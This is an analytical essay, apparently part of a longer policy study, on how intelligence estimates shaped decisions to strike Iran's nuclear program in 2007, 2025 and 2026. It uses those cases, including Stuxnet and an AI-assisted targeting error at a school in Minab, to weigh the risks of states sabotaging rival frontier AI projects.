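The record of past attacks on nuclear programs is discouraging for governments that want to wait for good evidence. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays, while wartime attacks often missed their targets. The successful attacks came well before a weapon was near, when the attacker had the weakest legal case and knew least about what it was attacking.

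### Four judgments about an AI project

A government thinking of sabotaging an AI project would have to judge what the facility is doing, how its owner plans to use the results, how soon the project will become dangerous, and whether sabotage would reduce the danger. Evidence about one of these questions may be of almost no help with the others. Suppose the government is 95 percent sure that a data center is training a frontier model. Assuming at each step that its earlier judgments are correct, it sees a 75 percent chance that the rival wants the model for domination, a 60 percent chance that waiting is too risky, and a 50 percent chance that sabotage would help. The chance that it is right about all four is about 21 percent. Conclusive proof of what the data center was doing, like the photographs from al-Kibar, would raise that only to 22.5 percent.

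A rival state has to judge whether the data center's chips are training a frontier model or running AI systems that do research, rather than serving customers. A spy inside the company could settle this, much as the photographs settled whether the Syrian building was a reactor. But the spy might not know about the project's other data centers.

The purpose of an AI project would be harder to judge than that of the reactor at al-Kibar. American officials could infer that the reactor was meant to produce plutonium by ruling out electricity and research. A frontier model has so many profitable uses that a government could never rule out all the innocent ones. It would need evidence of what the company or the rival government planned to do with the model, and those plans might not exist yet.

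Officials considering sabotage could easily confuse two deadlines. The first is the day training finishes, after which sabotage is much less useful. The second is the day the model could give the rival a decisive advantage, which might come years later or never. Officials would feel pressure from the first, as Israel did when the reactors were about to start. If they let the first pass and the second was far off, they might still have time for negotiation or inspections, but they would have lost their best chance to sabotage the project.

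The effect of sabotage depends mostly on how the rival responds. A company could restart from a saved copy of its half-trained model, and its researchers would still know how to build another. The larger danger is that a government with only a mild interest in superintelligence would react as Saddam did, by taking charge of a project that lacked direction, giving it far more money and hiding it. The saboteur would then face a more determined rival and know less about it.

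## The 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran and the reforms behind it

In November 2007, two months after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped trying to build a nuclear weapon four years earlier. President Bush later complained that their National Intelligence Estimate had tied his hands. The agencies wrote the estimate under rules adopted because of their errors about Iraq. It is probably the best-known intelligence report said to have prevented an attack. Its main judgment has held up well, but it is doubtful that an attack was coming.

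### What changed after Iraq

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. Until then, the director of the CIA also led the other intelligence agencies and was responsible for their joint estimates. This meant that when the agencies disagreed about Iraq's aluminum tubes, the person responsible for the joint estimate also led one side of the dispute. The act created a separate Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010) explains that the act also moved the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, into the new director's office. The CIA still had more analysts than any other agency.

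The act requires the director to make sure that agencies do alternative analysis, often called red teaming. This means assigning people to attack the leading conclusion or explain the same evidence another way. On Iraq, analysts never seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons. The director must also provide an ombudsman, an official to whom analysts can bring complaints about bias, political pressure or poor methods. The CIA officers who doubted Curveball might have used one. But an ombudsman depends on complaints, and the analysts interviewed after the Iraq war said nobody had pressured them.

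In June 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts in every agency. They have to explain how uncertain they are and why, separate evidence from assumptions, and point out where a judgment differs from an earlier one. Separating evidence from assumptions might have kept analysts from taking for granted that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. A companion directive that October required analysts to cite and describe their sources. Had that rule applied to the earlier work on Iraq, readers could have seen how much depended on Curveball.

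The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007) describes the extra checks that estimates go through, alongside the published judgments. The heads of the agencies that collect intelligence must assess in writing the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the main judgments. The CIA's clandestine service also checks that nobody has withdrawn or seriously questioned a source. This second check would probably have caught the known fabricator whose report seemed to confirm Curveball's. Curveball would have been harder to catch, because the Americans had little access to him.

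Agencies also rate their confidence in each key judgment, and a text box explains the ratings. Agencies that disagree must explain why, and their disagreement appears in the key judgments. The secret 2002 estimate on Iraq already had confidence levels and a State Department dissent, but the public paper left out much of this. These two reforms therefore dealt more with what readers saw than with how analysts thought.

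### The draft that had to be reopened

In their previous judgment on Iran, from May 2005, the agencies had high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons" despite international pressure. That judgment only updated an older estimate and was not a full reassessment, according to the weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007). The agencies were less confident about when Iran might have a bomb. *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that since the mid-1990s they had repeatedly put an Iranian bomb five to ten years away, and quotes an observer who called this a "rolling estimate".

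*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a study the CIA sponsored, describes how the new estimate came about. The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update its work. Members of Congress, worried that the administration was preparing for war with Iran, also demanded an estimate. By early June 2007 the council had a nearly final draft that confirmed the 2005 judgment. Then new intelligence arrived, and the drafters stopped to reconsider everything.

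Much of the new material seems to have come from intercepted conversations between Iranians. Linzer and Warrick (2007), in *US Finds That Iran Halted Nuclear Arms Bid in 2003*, reported a long internal debate over whether the intercepts were reliable. The journalist Gareth Porter describes them as personal communications from suspected weapons specialists. A senior official told Time magazine that the agencies had several streams of evidence.

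Iran had a motive to plant such conversations, since a reported halt would weaken the case for sanctions or an attack. The value of the evidence therefore depended heavily on how likely deception was. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thought there was a 10 percent chance that Iran had halted the work, and a 50 percent chance of intercepting such talk if it had. If there was a 2 percent chance that Iran would stage the talk when the work was continuing, hearing it should raise the probability of a halt to about 74 percent. If the chance of staging was 10 percent, the probability should rise to only about 36 percent.

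Michael Hayden, the CIA director, asked for more time and set up a red team to look for signs of disinformation. The team concluded that the material was not fake, according to an article reposted by Middle East Transparent. Another reason to doubt a deception was that Iran denied ever having had a weapons program, so faking a halt in 2003 would have meant admitting it had one before then.

The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and an annex set out other explanations for the new information. A staff responsible for analytic standards reviewed the draft separately. Zenko writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the process took 17 months, compared with 20 days for the Iraq estimate, though by Treverton's dates it took about a year.

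### The judgments and the footnote

The published judgments came with these levels of confidence:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran's military was working to develop nuclear weapons until fall 2003 | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The halt was mainly a response to international scrutiny and pressure | High |
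| Iran had not restarted the program as of mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb sometime in 2010–2015 | Moderate |

The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons program, because of gaps in the intelligence. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon before 2013. The key judgments included both disagreements, as the new rules required.

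In 2005, the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to build a bomb. They reversed that judgment in 2007. If the new estimate was right, Iran had already halted its weapons program by 2005, and the agencies had been wrong despite their high confidence.

A footnote to the first sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing and building a weapon, along with any secret work on converting and enriching uranium. It did not include Iran's declared civilian enrichment, which was continuing at Natanz. But Bush was campaigning for sanctions to stop enrichment, because making the material for a bomb takes longer than designing one. Treverton criticizes the key judgments for never explaining this. A hurried reader could conclude that the danger had passed even though Iran was still making progress on the slowest step.

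### Why the estimate became public

The agency heads approved the estimate on November 27, 2007, and decided to keep it secret. They put the halt in the first sentence because it was the biggest change since 2005, and Directive 203 required them to draw attention to changes. They expected their readers to be senior officials who knew that enrichment was the main concern.

Bush heard the findings the next day and decided over the weekend to release the key judgments, which came out on December 3. He expected the news to leak, and Vice President Dick Cheney agreed. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, noted that the 2005 conclusion was already public, so members of Congress would accuse the White House of hiding the change if the new findings stayed secret. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Congress had also asked for an unclassified summary.

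In remarks quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009), Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, complained that the White House had ordered the estimate's release but would not take responsibility for it. In his later *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, he agrees with Bush on one reason for publishing it: the United States had asked other countries to act on its old judgments, so it had to tell them when those judgments changed.

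Hadley felt unable to rewrite the text for the public. He believed that if he added context, Congress would compare the versions and accuse him of manipulation, as had happened over the 2002 paper on Iraq. Following lessons from Iraq, analysts had highlighted what was new, which suited expert readers, and officials then kept the public version faithful to the secret one. These two lessons conflicted, because the resulting first sentence was easy for everyone else to misread.

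### Whether the estimate stopped a strike

Bush's own memoir, *Decision Points*, is the main evidence that the estimate prevented an attack. Common Dreams' *Warmonger* (2010), a hostile commentary, quotes passages in which he writes that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side" and asks how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that, according to his own intelligence agencies, had no active weapons program. Some outsiders thought the same at the time. Bruce Riedel, who had spent 30 years in the CIA, told NPR Illinois (2007) that the United States could not possibly attack on its own now.

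But Bush had a reason to exaggerate the estimate's effect, since it excused him for leaving the problem to his successor. According to the Iran Times, he also writes that force would have been his last resort and that he "wasn't looking to start a war".

The people who would have had to carry out an attack already opposed it. Time names Defense Secretary Robert Gates; Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Admiral William Fallon, who commanded US forces in the region. Time calls the estimate the final factor in ruling out war. The Carnegie Endowment thought the estimate had ruled out an attack, but noted that senior officials had spent months trying to convince the world that the United States was not set on attacking. Cheney said in 2009 that he was probably more in favor of military action than any of his colleagues.

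A debate in May 2008 shows how much the estimate mattered once it was public. Israel had asked for equipment that would help it strike Iran's nuclear sites. *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007* (Lobe, 2014) quotes at length from the account in Gates's memoir *Duty*. (The title gives the wrong year. Gates places this debate a year after the argument over the Syrian reactor.) Gates told Bush that a strike would delay Iran by only one to three years, unite Iranians behind their government and provoke retaliation against Iraq, Lebanon and Gulf oil supplies. He added that "our own intelligence estimate would be used against us". Cheney disagreed with all of it, and Bush did not commit himself.

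Gates, the defense secretary, left the meeting so worried that he sent Bush a private message arguing against an attack. Nearly six months after the estimate came out, then, he did not think it had settled whether there would be an attack.

Under the strike rule from the worked example, an estimate changes someone's decision only if it moves the probability of a real threat across their threshold. Gates expected such severe retaliation that his threshold was presumably very high, so he would have opposed a strike anyway. Cheney feared an Iranian bomb so much that the estimate did not change his mind either. It could have mattered to Bush if his threshold was between theirs. But he thought the estimate might have understated the danger, and he told Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah that he was angry about it. It seems to have affected him mostly by making an attack harder to justify. The estimate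 probably made an already unlikely American strike even less likely.

### The case against the estimate

Many critics thought the first sentence misled people despite its footnote. John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, asked why it came first if it was not the most important point. Treverton calls this criticism overheated but not wrong. He thinks the key judgments should have opened with a prominent warning that they did not cover Iran's civilian program.

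Critics also blamed the estimate for weakening diplomacy. Gates later called it "a self-inflicted, grievous blow" to American policy, according to a review in a CIA journal. In an early 2008 interview quoted by Common Dreams, he said people assumed military action had been ruled out, and that this made it harder to tighten sanctions. Greg Schulte, then the US ambassador to the IAEA, said nothing had set back his work more. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, pointed out that the agencies had credited international pressure with stopping the weapons program, but releasing their findings reduced that pressure.

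These officials were in a good position to see the damage, but diplomacy did not collapse. In March 2008 the UN Security Council adopted a third round of sanctions, with 14 votes in favor and Indonesia abstaining. Those sanctions might have come sooner or been harsher without the estimate. Fingar thought the estimate should have helped diplomacy, because officials could conclude from it that they had little time but had an alternative to force.

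A third complaint is that analysts had overcorrected for their mistake on Iraq. Bush wondered whether they had tried so hard not to repeat it that they underestimated Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008) noted that estimates had missed real threats before. A 1962 estimate had said that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba.

The June draft is good evidence against overcorrection as the main explanation, because it still held that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons, more than four years after the invasion of Iraq and under the same managers. The intelligence changed between June and November, though the memory of Iraq may still have affected how analysts weighed it. Porter makes nearly the opposite criticism, arguing that the earlier estimates on Iran were as dramatic a failure as the one on Iraq, and that the agencies corrected them only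 because they happened to obtain the communications.

The reason Iran stopped is also uncertain. The agencies credited international pressure after the exposure of its secret nuclear sites, but Henry Kissinger suggested that Iran's leaders were frightened by the American invasions of neighboring Afghanistan and Iraq. The explanation matters because fear of invasion would have faded as American troops became tied down in those countries. Critics added that if the agencies took four years to notice the halt, they might be just as slow to notice a restart. The National Intelligence Council was itself unsure it would detect one quickly. The risk of slow detection is probably the best argument against relying on the estimate for long, though it does not show that the estimate was wrong in 2007.

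### What came to light later

In September 2009 Iran admitted that it was building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA that construction had begun in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images showing that work at the site had resumed in 2006. The estimate's footnote counted secret enrichment work as part of a weapons program. If Iran already meant the site for enrichment in 2006, the US intelligence agencies were wrong that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007, at least under their own definition. They had only moderate confidence in that judgment, and they had also predicted that Iran would probably use secret plants like Fordow if it made uranium for a bomb.

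Officials stood by the main conclusion after the discovery. In 2010 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the "bottom line assessments" still held. The Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010) predicted that the next estimate would acknowledge some continuing weapons research without retracting the finding of a 2003 halt.

The IAEA's December 2015 assessment is a more useful check because the agency was not defending its own earlier work. It found that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and that some activities continued afterward, though the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills.

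In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents described a project to build five warheads, which supports the judgment that Iran had a real weapons program. Papers from late 2003 showed officials planning to close the main project while continuing some of its work under a different cover. Israel presented this as proof that Iran had never given up on nuclear weapons, but it is equally consistent with a large program that ended and left some research behind.

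On this evidence, "halted" was broadly right about the organized effort to build a bomb but did not accurately describe all the work connected with it. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council doubted in 2007 that the halt covered the whole program, and their caution now looks better justified than the majority's high confidence. Anyone who read only the estimate's first sentence would have missed that doubt.

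### What an equivalent brake on AI sabotage would need

An estimate about a rival's AI project could easily repeat the problem of the footnote. Suppose analysts conclude that a Chinese laboratory has stopped letting AI systems do research without human direction, but continues to add chips and train larger models. The statement "China has halted its intelligence recursion" might be true and still leave a president thinking the danger had passed. If analysts reported that China was "expanding its AI program", a president might miss that the most feared work had stopped. Either estimate should begin by stating what has stopped and what continues.

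A government would also need analysts who understand frontier AI but work for neither an AI company nor the agency planning the sabotage, and they would be difficult to find. The Energy Department could challenge the CIA over Iraq's aluminum tubes because it had its own nuclear laboratories. Much of the best knowledge about frontier AI, however, is in private companies, which might benefit if someone sabotaged a foreign competitor. An intelligence agency planning the sabotage would have its own reasons to find the target threatening.

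They would also have to work quickly. The Iran estimate took a year or more, longer than most frontier training runs. The drafters could spend months on new evidence partly because they thought Iran would need at least two years, and very probably longer, to produce enough material for a bomb. An estimate on AI would have to be updated regularly, with alternative explanations prepared in advance. Otherwise, policymakers in a crisis would have to choose between an old estimate and one written in three weeks.

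The estimate restrained Bush mainly because he would have had to explain an attack in public, which covert sabotage does not require. The United States and Israel are widely reported to have created Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz after the estimate came out. If so, a public finding that Iran had halted its weapons program did not prevent sabotage of its enrichment plant, which the finding did not cover. Cyberattacks are among MAIM's early steps, so a similar estimate about an AI project might restrain missile strikes on data centers but do little to prevent the attacks most likely to come first.

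One remedy would be to require officials to show a few members of Congress the estimate, including any dissent, before approving sabotage. US law already requires presidents to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert action, but it sets no minimum standard for the evidence used to justify that action. The proposed rule would restrain only the United States, and outsiders know very little about how China's leaders test their intelligence.

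### The offices under pressure in 2025

The procedures still produced unwelcome findings in early 2025. In an April memo, the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, and noted that the FBI partly disagreed. President Trump had justified deportations by claiming that the government did direct the gang. According to emails that became public in May, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had pressed for changes so that the analysis could not be used against her or the president.

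That month Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. Analysts could reasonably have concluded instead that they might lose their jobs over a finding the president disliked. In August Gabbard announced plans to cut her office's staff by more than 40 percent. A smaller office could still write good estimates, but it would have fewer people to check sources and challenge conclusions.

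Some of the legal protections are also easier to undo than others. Only Congress can repeal the requirements for alternative analysis and an ombudsman, but a director can rewrite Directive 203 alone. Neither the law nor the directive requires a president to believe an estimate. In March 2025, Gabbard told Congress that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June, Trump said she was wrong, and within days the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

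## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran again. Before the first attack, US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. A similar finding in 2007 had made it harder for President Bush to justify an attack, but President Trump went ahead despite the 2025 finding.

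### Intentions and uranium

On March 25, 2025, Gabbard told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI*). But she said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons". She added that Iranians had begun to discuss the bomb openly after decades of taboo, which had probably emboldened the officials who wanted one.

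Estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb depended on what people were measuring. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reports that American analysts thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. *Israel claims Iran was close to nuclear weapons* (Nukta, 2025), citing CNN, quotes a senior US official who described Iran as "as close as you can get before building". Both assessments could be true, because Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60 percent, which takes most of the work of reaching the roughly 90 percent used in bombs, but it would still have had to build a working weapon.

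Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a more alarming account when he announced Israel's attack on June 13. He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb in a year or within a few months (TPS, 2025). Israel's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament called the threat "existential and imminent" (Meron, in *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*). A bomb months away is not imminent in the sense that justifies preemption, so the attack was preventive.

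Central Florida Public Media (2025) reported that Israeli officials have long tended to see any advance in Iran's nuclear program as movement toward a bomb, while American officials stressed that Khamenei had always stopped short of ordering one. This difference in interpretation explains some of the disagreement. But Netanyahu also claimed as fact that Iran had taken new steps toward a weapon, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Israel had evidence that the Americans lacked.

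Trump sided with Israel, saying that Iran had been very close to having a bomb. Asked about Gabbard's testimony, he told reporters, "I don't care what she said." Megerian and Klepper (2025) report in *America's spies say Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon* that Gabbard then blamed the media for misreading her and said that she and the president were "on the same page". Senator Mark Warner said that current intelligence had reconfirmed her original assessment (Fox News' *Trump says Tulsi Gabbard ‘wrong’ about Iran not having nuclear weapon capabilities*). Trump also said Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb. Sherman (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, found this close to the truth for bomb-grade uranium, but experts expected a weapon ready to launch to take anywhere from months to two years.

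### How much the June strikes destroyed

On June 22 American forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Defense Intelligence Agency soon estimated that the strikes had delayed the nuclear program by "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Officials told CNN that the enriched uranium had survived and the centrifuges were largely intact. Trump insisted the strikes had "obliterated" the program, and Gabbard said Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites.

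Later evidence partly supports each side. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), so the early reports about the centrifuges seem to have been too pessimistic. But the IAEA and Western governments believe that much of the uranium is intact (The Express Tribune, 2026). The delay also depends on what Iran would do next. Replacing three large plants could take years, while a small secret plant might be enough to finish enriching the surviving uranium. By late summer, American analysts estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon.

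### The uranium that inspectors lost

Before the attack, outsiders knew fairly precisely how much uranium Iran had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By the agency's calculations, the stock was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

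On June 12 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors visit. They planned to go on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

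In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into all but one of its 13 undamaged facilities at least once, and into none of the bombed ones. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, because a state could quickly divert enough for a bomb.

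Iran blames the attacks for the inspectors' absence. Its ambassador to the IAEA told the board that American and Israeli aggression had caused the situation (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*), and Iran later wrote that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its security while the threats continued. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran is choosing to keep them out, but an attacker could have predicted that choice, since anything inspectors learn about where the uranium is might help someone bomb it.

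Iran was already limiting inspections before the strikes. Since February 2021, it had kept inspectors out of the workshops where it made centrifuges and had refused the wider inspections meant to find undeclared sites. The June attack then ended the agency's ability to check the declared uranium, which was the best evidence anyone had.

Without inspectors, outsiders had only satellite pictures. In February 2026, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) described regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of its most enriched uranium. It also described activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose the agency could not determine. The vehicles at Isfahan might have been removing uranium, repairing damage or bringing cement to seal the entrance. Before June 2025, an inspector could have gone in and weighed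 the uranium to check whether any was missing.

### The war of February 2026

The IAEA's report is dated February 27. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before, and technical talks were due to begin in Vienna the following week. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28.

Trump repeatedly said he had acted because of an "imminent threat". On March 4 he told congressional leaders that without an attack within two weeks "they would've had a nuclear weapon", according to Time (2026). Netanyahu said that a few months after the June strikes Israel had again received "precise intelligence", this time that Iran was trying to rebuild and expand its capabilities deep underground (United with Israel). He also warned that Iran would soon be able to make hundreds of missiles a day.

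The US intelligence agencies did not support Trump's claim. In written testimony for a Senate hearing on March 18, Gabbard said that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild it. She left this out when she spoke, saying instead that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026). Asked about the omission, she said she had not had time to read the full text, according to Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*. The next day, she gave a House committee much the same account as she had given aloud in the Senate, and added that Iran was refusing inspectors access to key facilities (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

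The written and spoken versions could both be accurate, since a state can clear rubble and plan new plants without yet building any. But the spoken version would probably have worried people more, much as the CIA's public paper on Iraq in 2002 was more alarming than the secret estimate. Neither version describes a country two weeks from a bomb. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the agencies had found an imminent nuclear threat, Gabbard replied that only the president could determine what was imminent (ABC News (2026)). The president does have to decide whether a threat justifies war, but it is the intelligence agencies' job to estimate how soon a country could build a weapon.

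The war seems to have done little to Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. After two months of fighting, the uranium was still missing. American analysts still thought Iran could build a weapon within about a year if it chose to, the same estimate as the previous summer, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

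Inspectors now know even less. In the quarter before the IAEA board's meeting in November 2026, they visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The first attack had ended their access to the bombed sites, and after the second they lost access to most other sites.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in the southern city of Minab. Estimates of the number of children killed range from about 120 to the 168 that Iranian state media reported, along with 14 teachers. The strike was a mistake about one building, and would have been a mistake even if Trump had been right about Iran's nuclear program.

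American records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but nobody choosing targets saw the analyst's note because their computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats a more damning account from CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts may be right, since a general warning that a file is out of date is different from a note about what has changed.

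An internal Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps choose targets. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, and The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

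Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials and others who spoke to reporters also disagree about AI's part in the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the early speculation about AI was wrong, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people had left the wrong label in the records and relying on software to check targets is also a human decision. Software that works through old records quickly will repeat their errors just as fast and leave people less time to notice them.

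Longer target lists are also more likely to contain a mistake. If only one target in 200 were wrong, and the errors were independent, a list of 1,000 targets would contain five mistakes on average, and the chance that it contained none would be less than 1 percent.

The government was slow to acknowledge the error. Trump told reporters on March 7, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Until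 it does, the reported causes come mainly from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own offices.

### Ignored analysis or a different standard

Trump's remarks give the impression that he disregarded good analysis. He dismissed the 2025 assessment without saying what was wrong with it, and in 2026 he gave a deadline that his own intelligence agencies did not support.

But a president could have accepted all of Gabbard's March 2025 testimony and still had a reasonable case for attacking. Iran already had the uranium, and Khamenei could have changed his mind quickly. If there was a 30 percent chance that Iran would decide within five years to build a bomb, and a 40 percent chance that other countries would then find out too late to stop it, the chance of a bomb that nobody could stop would be 12 percent. Under the strike rule, a government that thought the benefit of preventing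 this was nine times the harm of a mistaken attack would have a threshold of 10 percent, so it would attack even if it was certain that Iran was not building a bomb at the time.

The same reasoning can also count against an attack. Suppose the strikes raised the chance that Iran would decide to build a bomb to 50 percent, and the loss of inspectors raised the chance of finding out too late to 70 percent. The chance of both happening would be 35 percent. The damage to Iran's plants would then have to defeat about two-thirds of such attempts just to bring the risk back down to 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government that attacks because of a rival's capability has to consider how the attack will affect the rival's intentions and its own knowledge of them.

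The argument from capability is much stronger for June 2025 than for February 2026. By 2026 Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins and talks were under way. The best remaining reason for alarm was that nobody knew where the uranium was, partly because of the first attack. Trump also did not argue from capability. He said that Iran was about to have a bomb, perhaps because that is easier to explain to the public than saying that Iran was not building one but was too close to having one.

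American intelligence therefore indicates that the June 2025 attack was a response to a false alarm if the alarm was that Iran was building a bomb. If the alarm was instead that Iran could build one fairly soon after deciding to, it was true, and the intelligence agencies had said so themselves.

The 2007 estimate and the 2025 testimony were both public, so publishing an unwelcome finding is not enough to restrain a president. Trump said the agencies were wrong. Israel had also started bombing before he decided to join, and an American estimate could not bind the Israeli government.

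### Iran as a model for sabotaging AI

In September 2025, between the two attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja described MAIM as a form of preemption "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison supports their view that a powerful state will sometimes attack a project before it produces a weapon, even without agreement that it will produce one.

The Iran case is less encouraging about mistakes. The line that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to enforce is against an activity, intelligence recursion. American intelligence had found that Iran was not building a bomb, but the United States attacked because of how close Iran was to being able to build one. If states treated AI the same way, a laboratory could become a target once it was able to start a recursion, even if it had not started one. Several companies might soon have that ability, and they could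 not lose it without giving up their best models.

After an attack on a data center, the surviving chips and model weights could become as hard to trace as Iran's uranium. The victim would have good reason to move them and to stop publishing anything about its progress, such as the share of code changes that still need a person. No inspectors visit AI projects now, so a saboteur would have less access to lose than the IAEA did. But it might lose the chance of getting inspections later, and the more stable versions of MAIM depend on those inspections.

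Data centers may also come under attack for reasons other than fear of a dangerous model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that they will attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attacker with that motive doesn't need to know what the chips are computing. But the owner's government might mistake the attack for an attempt to stop its AI program, and respond to a threat the attacker never meant to make.

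## Accidents taken for sabotage, and sabotage blamed on the wrong state

A state whose AI project fails has to decide whether someone sabotaged it and, if so, who. Iran faced the same problem at Natanz, where for a long time it mistook sabotage for ordinary breakdowns.

### Broken centrifuges at Natanz

The computer worm Stuxnet did much of its damage to Iran's centrifuges before the Iranians knew they were under attack. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes the operation from interviews with unnamed American, European and Israeli officials. Centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, while the worm kept the control-room readings normal. One of the planners said they had expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

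The Iranians had good reason to think so. Their centrifuges were an old, unreliable design, and up to 10 percent could break in a normal year. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. At the normal rate, a plant with about 8,700 centrifuges would lose a little over 200 in three months. The losses were clearly abnormal, but a bad batch of parts could also have caused them.

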